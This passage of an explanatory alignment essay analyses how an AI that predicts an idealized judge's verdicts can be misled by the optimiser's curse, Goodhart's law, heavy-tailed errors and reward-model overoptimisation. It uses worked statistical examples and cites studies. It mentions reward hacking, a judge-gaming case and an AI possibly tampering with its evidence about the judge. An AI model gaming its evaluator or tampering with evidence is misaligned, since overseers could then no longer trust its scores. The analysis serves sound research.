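Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably not a good testing ground. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. The researchers couldn't separate differences in participants' skill from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may not have differed in skill at all. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn from the wording which questions people find hard. The regression did well by using other people's answers to the same question, but the researchers pointed out that a model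 that relies only on such answers cannot handle a question nobody has answered. Every new plan an AI invents would be a question of this kind.

### Language models as predictors of experts

The 2018 team also tried language models, but struggled to train them on so little data without overfitting. Current models learn far more in pretraining, so a few hundred slow judgments can now improve their predictions.

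*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents expert ratings of 951 critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. Those who disagreed strongly discussed the case and could add a revised rating. A follow-up, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, trained the language model Qwen 3.6-27B to predict these ratings without writing out any reasoning. The model's error is roughly the share of pairs of critiques that it ranks in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the expert rated far apart. Averaged over five ways of dividing the data, a short training run closed about half the gap in error between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that did write out its reasoning. In one of the five, the short run reduced the error from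 0.111 to 0.076, and a longer run on only 262 critiques reduced it to 0.053.

This is good evidence that a fast model can learn to predict the judgments experts reach after ten minutes of thought, but weaker evidence that the model follows the arguments. The gains came mostly from spotting bad critiques, and Cooper and colleagues warn that good and bad critiques in their data also differ in style. The trained model kept its advantage on reworded critiques, which rules out simple reliance on phrasing. Cooper and colleagues still expect that a system trained to score well with this model would find ways to exploit the model's weaknesses.

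None of this uses quick human judgments. *REALM* (2026) is closer to the original idea of mixing cheap labels with good ones. It trains a language model on labels from many people and estimates how reliable each person is, by treating every label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess. This suits careless annotators. But if a first impression misleads nearly everyone in the same direction, the quick judgments agree with one another and don't look like random guesses.

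### Predicting how opinions change

A deliberative poll surveys a representative group, gives its members balanced information and time for discussion, and surveys them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the aim is to learn what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. The poll resembles an idealized judge that researchers can run for a few days, so they can compare a model's predicted change of opinion with a real one.

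Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave language models the profiles of 526 American voters from a 2019 poll, together with balanced briefings. On five questions about the opposing party, scored from 0 to 10, the real voters became 0.21 points less hostile. GPT-5.1, answering as these voters, became 0.50 points more hostile. Three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the voters, and a fifth model hardly changed. When they replaced the briefings with irrelevant articles about pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both became 0.75 points less hostile.

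Newer models had similar trouble with a South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used six models to simulate 498 participants based on survey records. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after they received information, and was 59.2% after a three-day session. In the simulations, initial support ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. The information lowered support in five of the six models, and after the simulated debate all six had a majority for stopping. The results were similar when the artificial participants could not see one another's arguments.

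The tests put the models at a disadvantage. Each simulated Korean was described by only five personal details, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. Predicting a crowd's opinions from so little information is also harder than predicting the opinions of one well-known judge. Still, a model that mispredicts how three days of deliberation change people's opinions is a poor guide to what centuries of deliberation would do.

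### Distilling a slower judge

Another approach builds long deliberation out of short pieces. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested on small problems, a person H works with a fast model X:

1. H receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones. Copies of X answer these, and H combines their answers. The paper calls this assisted judge Amplify(H, X).
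2. X trains on the assisted judge's answers until it can give similar ones directly. This step is distillation, in which a fast program learns to imitate a slower process.
3. H works with the improved X, which makes a better assisted judge for X to imitate, and the cycle repeats.

After many rounds, X should approximate an enormous team of copies of H. Ought regarded predicting slow judgments as a simplified version of the early distillation steps.

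The experiments covered five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program stood in for H. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers. Christiano and colleagues cautioned that this does not show whether people can break up interesting real questions. They could check X against known answers on the toy tasks, but a question of value has no such answer, and the only standard is how H chooses to combine the pieces.

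Errors can grow quickly in this process. Suppose X gets 1 answer in 100 wrong, H relies on ten of its answers, and any wrong one spoils the result:

- The assisted judge is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, about 9.6%.
- X learns to imitate this judge perfectly, so X is now wrong 9.6% of the time. The next judge again relies on ten answers and is wrong about 63% of the time.
- X imitates that judge, and the one after it is almost always wrong.

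In this example, X adds no errors of its own when it imitates the judge, but a real model would. However, H can check the answers by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer. This reduces the initial 1% error rate to about 0.03% if the errors are independent. Three copies of the same model may well make the same mistake, and then the vote does not help.

Copying alone seems less dangerous. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. When each round started again from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same, and in one such setting only 12 of 270 runs strengthened them. Traits grew reliably in some experiments where each round continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer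 its predecessor's outputs. None of these experiments combined answers to solve harder questions, the step that multiplies errors in the example above.

### From a day to several centuries

Without a way to build the long deliberation from pieces, the AI has to extend a trend. Write V_t(a) for the score the judge would give option a after thinking for time t. The verdict V(a) is this score at the end of the deliberation, perhaps after 500 years. Suppose that people have judged options for a minute, an hour and a day, and that the AI has learned to predict the last of these. If it uses that prediction as its estimate S(a), the error has two parts:

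e(a) = [S(a) − V_day(a)] + [V_day(a) − V(a)]

The designers can measure the first part by asking people to think for a day about new options, and more data will usually reduce it. The second part is the change that would happen between the first day and the end. One-day judgments can't measure this change, however many the designers collect, because deliberations that agree at a minute, an hour and a day can still end in any verdict. The AI can add a correction for the expected change, but that correction needs its own justification.

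The gap is also very large. A day is 1,440 times as long as a minute, and 500 years is more than 180,000 times as long as a day.

Evans and colleagues offered one possible justification by comparing human thought to an "anytime" algorithm, which has an answer ready at any moment and a better one later. On this view, quick judgments are rough approximations to slow ones, and the approximation gradually improves. They acknowledged an exception for long calculations, where a person may have no idea of the answer until the calculation is finished. In a similar illustration from Evans's slides, a person judging a claim about economic policy stays at 50% at every time limit up to nine minutes, but her final judgment after long research is 20%.

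Another possible justification is that opinions settle down. A pilot study of political statements used different participants and time limits. As the limit rose from 20 seconds to 60, 180 and then 540, people's answers crossed from one side of 50% to the other in 12%, 11% and 5% of cases. Each limit was three times the one before, and reaching 500 years would take about 16 more triplings. Over those triplings, a hundred questions would produce about five further changes of mind if the rate halved each time, but about eighty if it stayed at 5%. Three figures are too few to show which is more likely. The fall to 5% also doesn't prove that people had settled, since most of them stopped well before their time ran out.

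The pilot also shows that confidence is a poor sign of convergence. On the political statements, the share of correct answers rose from 56% for the quickest judgments to 65% for the slowest, but the average squared error also tended to rise, because people became confident faster than they became accurate.

Knowing the trend in average opinion would not be enough either. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three large deliberative polls changed order in their opinions instead of all shifting together. If the ranking of options also changed during a long deliberation, an AI could predict the average score correctly and still choose the wrong option.

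A better test would keep the longest deliberations out of the training data entirely. A model could learn from judgments made within an hour to predict those made after a week, then learn from judgments made over weeks to predict those made over years. Even the strictest version of the 2018 study left some slow judgments in the training data. Repeated success would support extending the trend a little further, but it would be weaker evidence about centuries of deliberation, which leave far more time for new ideas.

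### When more thought reverses the verdict

One of the arguments Cooper and colleagues collected is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

A quick reader may reject the argument because the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 scored the strength of this criticism at 0.9 out of 1. With more thought, the reader notices that the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody ought to do anything, so the argument seems to survive. Three experts gave the criticism overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. But the argument does fail, for a reason the quick reader missed. The second premise covers Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs too, so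 it implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same experts rated this criticism between 0.95 and 1.

The reader's opinion of the argument has reversed twice. An AI with data only on the first two stages would see opinion moving in the argument's favour, with no sign that a third stage was coming. If it extended that trend, its prediction would move further from the final verdict.

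Extra time can also change which kind of thinking produces a judgment. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules*, a 2025 paper, discusses earlier research in which people who had to wait before judging whether someone broke a rule kept closer to its wording, apparently because the delay let them suppress an immediate moral reaction. Suppose a park bans vehicles and an ambulance drives in to save a child. A person may first judge that the driver broke no rule, then decide half a minute later that he did. After a year of thinking about what rules are for, she might return to her first answer.

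## The optimiser's curse

Suppose an AI overrates some options and underrates others when it estimates the verdict, but its errors cancel out over many options. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will still be too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proved that it follows from choosing this way.

They wrote for decision analysts, who advise companies on choices such as how to develop an oil field, but their setting resembles that of an idealized judge. They define an option's true value as the value an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. A company might pay $50,000 for a study that estimates this value, when finding it exactly would cost millions. The true value corresponds to the verdict V(a), and the study's figure to the estimate S(a).

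### Why the winning estimate is too high

An estimate of an option's verdict is unbiased if its possible errors average zero, whatever the verdict is. The shopper with the torn receipts is unbiased if her guesses for receipts totalling £312 average £312, and likewise for every other total.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let b be the option with the highest verdict and c the option the AI chooses, which is the one with the highest estimate. b and c may be the same option.

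1. The AI chose c for its high estimate, so S(c) ≥ S(b).
2. No option has a higher verdict than b, so V(c) ≤ V(b).
3. Together these give S(c) − V(c) ≥ S(b) − V(b).
4. The estimate of b is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side is the disappointment, and its average therefore cannot be negative.

The verdicts alone determine b, the option with the best verdict, so the error in its estimate still averages zero. The errors do affect which option is c, the one with the highest estimate, because a large upward error makes an option more likely to come top. The expected disappointment is above zero whenever another option has some chance of getting a higher estimate than b. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of one another or to follow a bell curve.

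### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero. The estimates are unbiased and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since every option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

The figure is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which gives around 2 for thirty options. Each additional option adds less than the one before. If the shopper's hundred receipts all came to £300 and her guesses had a standard deviation of £20, her highest guess would average about £350.

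Options of equal value are an extreme case, since even perfect estimates could not separate them. Smith and Winkler therefore also simulated three options with true values some distance apart, such as −1, 0 and 1. A mistake in the simulation made the published disappointments too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction with these figures:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
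|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, and the wrong figures still appear elsewhere, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes. With the correct figures, disappointment fades slowly as the gap grows. At a gap of 1, the chooser picks the best option almost three times in four but should still expect a result about half a standard deviation below the estimate.

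Errors that all options share have less effect. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each either too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75% of cases, so the winning estimate is too high on average. If the two errors always match, the winning estimate is too high or too low equally often, so the expected disappointment is zero. An AI makes this second kind of error when it misjudges how strict its judge is in general. It may be wrong about every option, but the mistake doesn't affect which one it picks.

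### More search and better choices

The options in a real search differ in value, and most are mediocre. Suppose the verdicts on the options are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have the same distribution and are independent of the verdicts. Each estimate is the sum of a verdict and an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. Verdicts and errors vary equally, so on average half of a high estimate is verdict and half is error.

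*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the average highest value among n normal draws, which holds for n up to 100 million. The highest value averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for ten draws, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.87 for a million. Multiplying these figures by 1.41 gives the winner's average estimate, and half of that is the winner's average verdict.

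| Options searched | Winner's estimate | Winner's verdict | Disappointment | Highest verdict available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.87 |

When the AI searches a million options instead of ten, the disappointment roughly triples, but so does the winner's verdict. An overseer who capped the search at ten options to limit the disappointment would therefore end up with a much worse option. In this example the curse is no reason to search less, although that can change if some options have much larger errors than others.

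The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), writing that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. A simulation by the blogger titotal in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) supports this. It ranked thirty imaginary charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, with estimation errors half as large. Over ten thousand runs, the top charity's estimate was typically about 50 lives, or around 25%, too high. That charity was still the best one slightly more than half the time, and a donor who wanted to save the most lives should still have picked it.

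*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with choosing treatments from randomised experiments, distinguishes disappointment from regret. Disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. Regret is the best option's true value minus the chosen option's true value. In the search through a thousand options, the average disappointment is 2.29. The best option's true value averages 3.24 and the chosen option's averages 2.29, so the average regret is 0.95. An AI that estimated every option at 0 and picked at random would have an average disappointment of 0 but an average regret of 3.24.

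The inflated estimate does cause harm when the AI uses it for something besides ranking. Suppose that carrying out any of the ten options has a downside worth 1.5 on the judge's scale. The top option's estimate is 2.18, so the AI calculates a gain of 0.68 and goes ahead. The option is worth only 1.09 on average, so the AI loses 0.41 on average. Its ranking was as good as its information allowed, but it should have done nothing. Gelman's example is a tree of decisions in which the planner picks the better-looking option at each branch and then uses the same estimates to value the whole tree. The tree will look more valuable than it is, even if each pick is sensible.

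### Auctions, regression to the mean and Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse resembles an older finding about auctions, the winner's curse. When several oil companies bid for a tract of land that is worth the same to all of them, the company whose experts give the most optimistic estimate tends to win and to pay too much. In *The Winner's Curse* (1988), the economist Richard Thaler describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. Their estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bid averaged $10.01 across 48 auctions.

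Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. The winner may pay more than the object is worth and lose money, or she may merely make less than she expected. Only the second form carries over directly to an AI that chooses by estimates, because the AI has no rivals and a high estimate causes it no loss unless it spends in proportion to that estimate. In an auction many people estimate one object, whereas an optimiser estimates many different options. In both cases, more competing estimates give more reason to suspect that the winning one is too high. This applies more to a bidder who has beaten fifty rivals than to one who has beaten two, and it also applies to an AI whose top choice has beaten a million alternatives.

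Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. Students with the best marks in one exam tend to do somewhat worse in the next, and those with the worst marks tend to do better, because luck contributed to those extreme marks. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) classes the optimiser's curse as an instance of this. Regression to the mean is broader because it occurs at both ends of the scale, even when nobody makes a choice. The lowest estimate in a search is usually too low, but this causes no disappointment because the AI never acts on that option.

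Goodhart's law is broader. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind such failures:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. This is the mechanism of the optimiser's curse.
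- Extremal: the measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for.
- Causal: acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters test scores has not taught anyone anything.
- Adversarial: somebody else exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

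How much an AI should search depends on which mechanism is at work. With equal, independent errors, the regressional mechanism still leaves the chosen option better than a random one, and more search improves it further. Under the other mechanisms, more search can make the chosen option worse. In an extremal failure, for example, an estimator that learned the judge's views from ordinary plans may give meaningless scores to plans unlike any it has seen.

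Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, combined the two ideas in *Goodhart's Curse*. He argues that a powerful AI that maximises an imperfect measure of human values will in effect seek out the places where the measure is too high, and will find more of them as it grows more capable. He concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for this. He gives a counterexample, much like the table above, in which the measure and the true value are positively correlated and jointly normal. Picking the option with the highest measure is then the best strategy and will probably yield a very high true value. The case for catastrophe therefore needs an assumption about the errors beyond their existence.

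### When nobody sees the verdict

Oil companies eventually find out how much oil they bought. Thaler reports a calculation of the returns on 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 1954 to 1969. The companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease, and 62% of the leases produced nothing. A second analysis with different assumptions found that the companies made profits, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more with lower bids. The analysts disagreed about the size of the mistake, but they had drilling results to work from.

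People learn less from this kind of feedback than one might hope. In another experiment that Thaler describes, 69 business students bid for a company whose value to its owner was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The company would be worth 50% more to the student, and the owner, who knew its value, accepted any bid that covered it. If the owner accepts a bid of $60, the company is worth at most $60 to him. That makes it worth $30 to him on average and $45 to the student, who can expect to lose $15. Every positive bid loses money on average for the same reason. The students played twenty rounds and saw the company's true value after each one, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

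Companies that follow a decision analyst's advice have weaker evidence. Smith and Winkler note that a company typically never learns the true value of the option it chose, because it sees only one outcome, which depends partly on luck. Over many decisions the luck averages out, and the average gap between outcomes and estimates approaches the expected disappointment. A company that keeps records could discover, for example, that its chosen projects earn 20% less than forecast, and discount its next forecast accordingly.

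An AI that predicts an idealized judge's verdicts can learn from experience about only part of its error. Suppose it recommends flooding a valley to make a reservoir, because it predicts that the reservoir will supply a million people and that the judge would consider this worth the loss of the valley. People can later check whether the water arrives, but not whether the judge would have approved after thinking for five hundred years. If the AI overestimated her approval, V(a) is lower than S(a), but nobody ever observes the difference, however many such decisions the AI makes.

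Asking the AI how well its choices turned out doesn't help, because it would score them with the same estimator it used to choose them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which all policies are equally good, but evaluating the chosen policy with the model used to choose it still shows a gain.

If people can run the judge on a sample of cases, they need to include options that the AI would choose. An unbiased estimator's errors average about zero on a random sample, so such a sample can fail to show that the estimator overrates the options the AI picks.

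If nobody can run the judge, the AI can still re-estimate the chosen option's verdict by a different method. In the search through a thousand options, suppose the second method is as accurate as the first. Half the variance in each method's errors comes from misconceptions about the judge that both methods share, and the rest is independent. The winner's first estimate then averages 4.58 and its second averages 3.44, while the true verdict averages 2.29. The second estimate therefore reveals half of the first one's overestimate. If the methods shared all their errors, the second estimate would also average 4.58, and the AI would take the agreement as confirmation.

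## How search finds the options that are overrated

When the errors on all options have the same typical size, an AI that searches more finds better options, even though it overestimates them by more. But real estimators are more accurate on some options than on others. An AI that has learned to predict a judge's verdicts will usually predict well on plans like those it learned from and badly on plans unlike them.

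Suppose a search considers 1,000 plans whose verdicts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 990 familiar plans and 5 for the 10 unfamiliar ones. All the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and are independent of the verdicts. The unfamiliar plans are as good on average as the familiar ones.

The verdicts have a variance of 1. Among the familiar plans, the errors have a variance of 0.25, so on average four fifths of a high estimate comes from the verdict. The best-looking familiar plan has an average estimate of about 3.6 and an average verdict of about 2.9. Among the ten unfamiliar plans, which make up 1% of the total, the errors have a variance of 25, so on average only 1/26 of a high estimate comes from the verdict. The best-looking unfamiliar plan has an average estimate of about 7.85 and an average verdict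 of about 0.3. Its estimate is higher than every familiar plan's 93% of the time, so the search usually selects it.

The table keeps the unfamiliar share at 1% and changes the size of the search.

| Plans searched | Chance that an unfamiliar plan wins | Winner's estimate | Winner's verdict | Verdict if the AI searches only familiar plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7.9 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
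| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 12.8 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 19.6 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

A search through 100 plans includes only one unfamiliar plan, which usually loses. At 1,000 plans, the winner usually comes from the unfamiliar group, and the average verdict drops from 1.7 to 0.5. Larger searches raise the average verdict again, but so slowly that at a million plans it is still less than half of what it was at 100. The estimate rises with each increase in search size, so an AI that saw only its own estimates would think that each larger search had found a better plan.

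### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky illustrates Goodhart's curse with an agent that has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the estimates for those have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, yet one of the losing actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for choosing at random.

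The damage depends on how bad the overrated options are. In the search through 1,000 plans they were ordinary, so the AI wasted its effort and ended up with a plan slightly better than average. In Yudkowsky's example they are harmful, so searching is worse than not searching.

He also points to an asymmetry that may help explain when the curse is severe. The best option can score well on a measure even when the top-scoring option is terrible. For example, if an AI measures happiness by counting smiles, a world of truly happy people would score above average because it would contain more smiles than today's. But a world full of microscopic smiley faces would score vastly higher and contain no happiness.

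### How a predicted verdict goes wrong

Manheim and Garrabrant separated mechanisms that lead to different mistakes about a judge. Their simple model of the regressional case gives every option the same amount of noise. The 1,000 plans differ from that model only in having unequal noise, which is enough to make more search harmful over part of the range.

In the extremal case, the estimator can be nearly perfect on everything it learned from. Suppose the judge values extra free time, with diminishing and eventually negative returns. The verdict on a plan that gives everyone h extra hours a week is h − 0.04h². An estimator that has seen only plans with up to five extra hours has learned the straight line S = 0.8h. Within that range it is never wrong by more than 0.25. The best plan gives people 12.5 hours and earns a verdict of 6.25, but the AI picks the largest number it can, say 40 hours,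 which has an estimate of 32 and a verdict of −24. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The simplification worked only because the missing term was small in the observed region. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself is different outside that region. For example, an estimator that has learned how the judge compares plans for human societies might have to score a plan for a society of digital minds, where new questions arise.

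The adversarial case requires another agent with its own goal. Suppose the AI chooses among building proposals from contractors, and its estimator overrates proposals that mention future generations. Across all possible proposals, this error is unrelated to a contractor's profit. But a contractor who knows about the error can submit only proposals that are profitable and mention future generations often. When the AI then selects for high estimates, the winners are disproportionately profitable for the contractor. Even a weak preference from the contractor is enough, because the AI's own search does most of the selecting.

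An AI could also tamper with its evidence about the judge, which would be a causal failure, but whether it would have a reason to depends on its goal.

### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the tail of the error distribution, which covers the extreme errors, can determine whether selecting for a high estimate improves the outcome at all. In one of its models, the AI picks a random option from those whose estimate is at least some threshold t, and the paper examines how the average verdict changes as t rises.

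A simplified case shows why tails matter. Suppose half of all options have a verdict of 1 and half have a verdict of 0. A good option reaches the threshold if its error is at least t − 1, and a bad one needs an error of at least t. Among the options that pass, the odds of good to bad are therefore

P(e ≥ t − 1) / P(e ≥ t)

With normal errors of standard deviation 1, these odds are about 7 to 1 at a threshold of 2 and 110 to 1 at a threshold of 5. A bad option needs a slightly larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and slightly larger errors are much rarer. Suppose instead that errors are as often low as high and exceed any x above 1 with probability 1/(2x²). The odds are then 4 to 1 at a threshold of 2, but only 1.6 to 1 at 5 and 1.02 to 1 at 100. Errors above 100 are almost as common as errors above 99, so a very high estimate is almost no help in telling good options from bad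 ones.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues show that the average verdict rises without limit as t rises if three conditions hold:

- The errors are independent of the verdicts.
- The ratio P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) tends to zero. Normal errors satisfy this.
- The verdicts have a finite average and no upper limit.

They also show that the average verdict falls back to that of a random option, so that extreme selection gains nothing, under these conditions:

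- The errors are again independent of the verdicts, which have a finite average.
- The errors are subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. If the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it.
- The verdicts have a sufficiently lighter tail. For some p above 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(e > t) tends to zero.

The favourable theorem applies to the search with 990 familiar and 10 unfamiliar plans, because the errors on those plans follow a mixture of two normal distributions, which is light-tailed. The winner's verdict grows without bound as the number of plans increases, but it has reached only 0.8 after a million plans. The theorem's guarantee about the limit is therefore of little use for predicting the result of a search of realistic size.

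Whether the errors are independent of the verdicts matters as much as how heavy their tails are. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, verdicts are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a verdict lies between −1 and 1, its estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise the estimate is exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for every verdict. An option with an estimate of 5 or more is either exceptional or mediocre with a large error. The mediocre options outnumber the exceptional ones by more than ten thousand to one, and the ratio grows as the threshold rises, so the average verdict of the selected options levels off. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but in this set-up it is 1, because the mediocre options with verdicts close to 1 need the smallest errors to pass. An estimator of a long deliberation could easily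 have errors of this kind, for instance if it was accurate for obviously good and bad plans but unreliable for everything in between.

Some judges score options only between 0 and 1, as in QACI. If the estimates have the same range, no error can exceed 1, so the errors cannot have heavy tails. But the search can still choose an option with an estimate of 1 and a verdict of 0.

### The rise and fall in language models

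Developers of language models face this problem in practice because people cannot read and score every answer during training. Instead, the developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model's score corresponds to S and people's preferences to V.

To measure what happens as this optimisation gets stronger, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, which could score as many answers as they liked. They tracked the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of a model's answers has moved from where it started. As the divergence grew, the gold score at first rose roughly with its square root and later declined, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Picking the best of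 n answers produces a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model, and for selection among finished answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines how well an answer's rank by proxy score matches its true quality within a fixed pool of answers.

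Aouad and colleagues added the amount of training data to the picture. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies that learned from it had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and let the gold model compare up to 300,000 pairs. With M comparisons, the attainable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that data and optimisation limit each other. Once K exceeds about log M, the data contains no more information to guide optimisation, and optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors. When data is the limit, adding more helps slowly, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

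The decline that Gao and colleagues found seems to conflict with the favourable theorem about tails, under which light-tailed, independent errors should not produce a decline. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, although one test was ambiguous. A targeted search for texts with extreme scores found none high enough to indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the decline is that the errors depend on quality, because whatever wrongly raises an answer's score also makes the answer worse. They leave open that Gao's reward models had heavier tails, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open ones.

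Mistakes of this kind also occur outside training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model judged another's explanations. Revised instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

### An exact model with five outputs

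Wahi also built a model small enough to calculate exactly. In it, a system can produce five outputs, each with a fixed probability, a true reward and a score from each of two faulty evaluators.

| Output | Probability | True reward | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
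| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Evaluator A is nearly right about common outputs but badly overrates two rare ones. Evaluator B overrates the commonest output and is nearly right about the rest. The system draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Its average results follow directly from the probabilities:

| Draws | Score from A | True reward, using A | Score from B | True reward, using B |
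|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With evaluator A, a few draws are likely to include the excellent output c but unlikely to include d or e, so the true reward peaks at eight draws. With more draws, the overrated outputs appear and are selected, and the true reward falls towards 0.10, well below what a single random draw gives. With evaluator B, the overrated output is common, so the true reward falls from the second draw onwards.

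Wahi compared this with a restricted optimiser that could shift the probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount. With evaluator A, its true reward ended at 0.60, because it could not concentrate on the rare outputs. With evaluator B, its true reward fell to 0.04. Restricting the search helps only if it keeps the optimiser from reaching the serious errors.

The model proves that this pattern can arise from selection alone, without learning or deception. It gives no evidence about how common the pattern is, since Wahi chose the numbers. The more likely result of training on ordinary cases seems to be an evaluator that is good on ordinary outputs and bad on rare ones, which is the kind that produces the misleading early rise.

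### Wings that the simulator cannot score

The engineering benchmark *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of an evaluator that takes a lot of computing to run. Optimisers had to design an aircraft wing, described by 38 numbers, with a high ratio of lift to drag. A fluid-dynamics simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours per wing, while a learned model predicts the same result in about a second. In each run, an optimiser could use up to 4,096 predictions and 32 simulations before recommending one wing. Yang and colleagues ran every optimiser ten times at each of three loads.

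Three of the methods used the same basic search, which repeatedly generates designs near the most promising ones so far. They differed in how they used the simulations. The "no feedback" method searched using only predictions, then simulated the 32 wings with the highest predictions. The "selection" method used each simulation to decide which of its stored wings to try next. The "guided" method also used the results to generate new wings.

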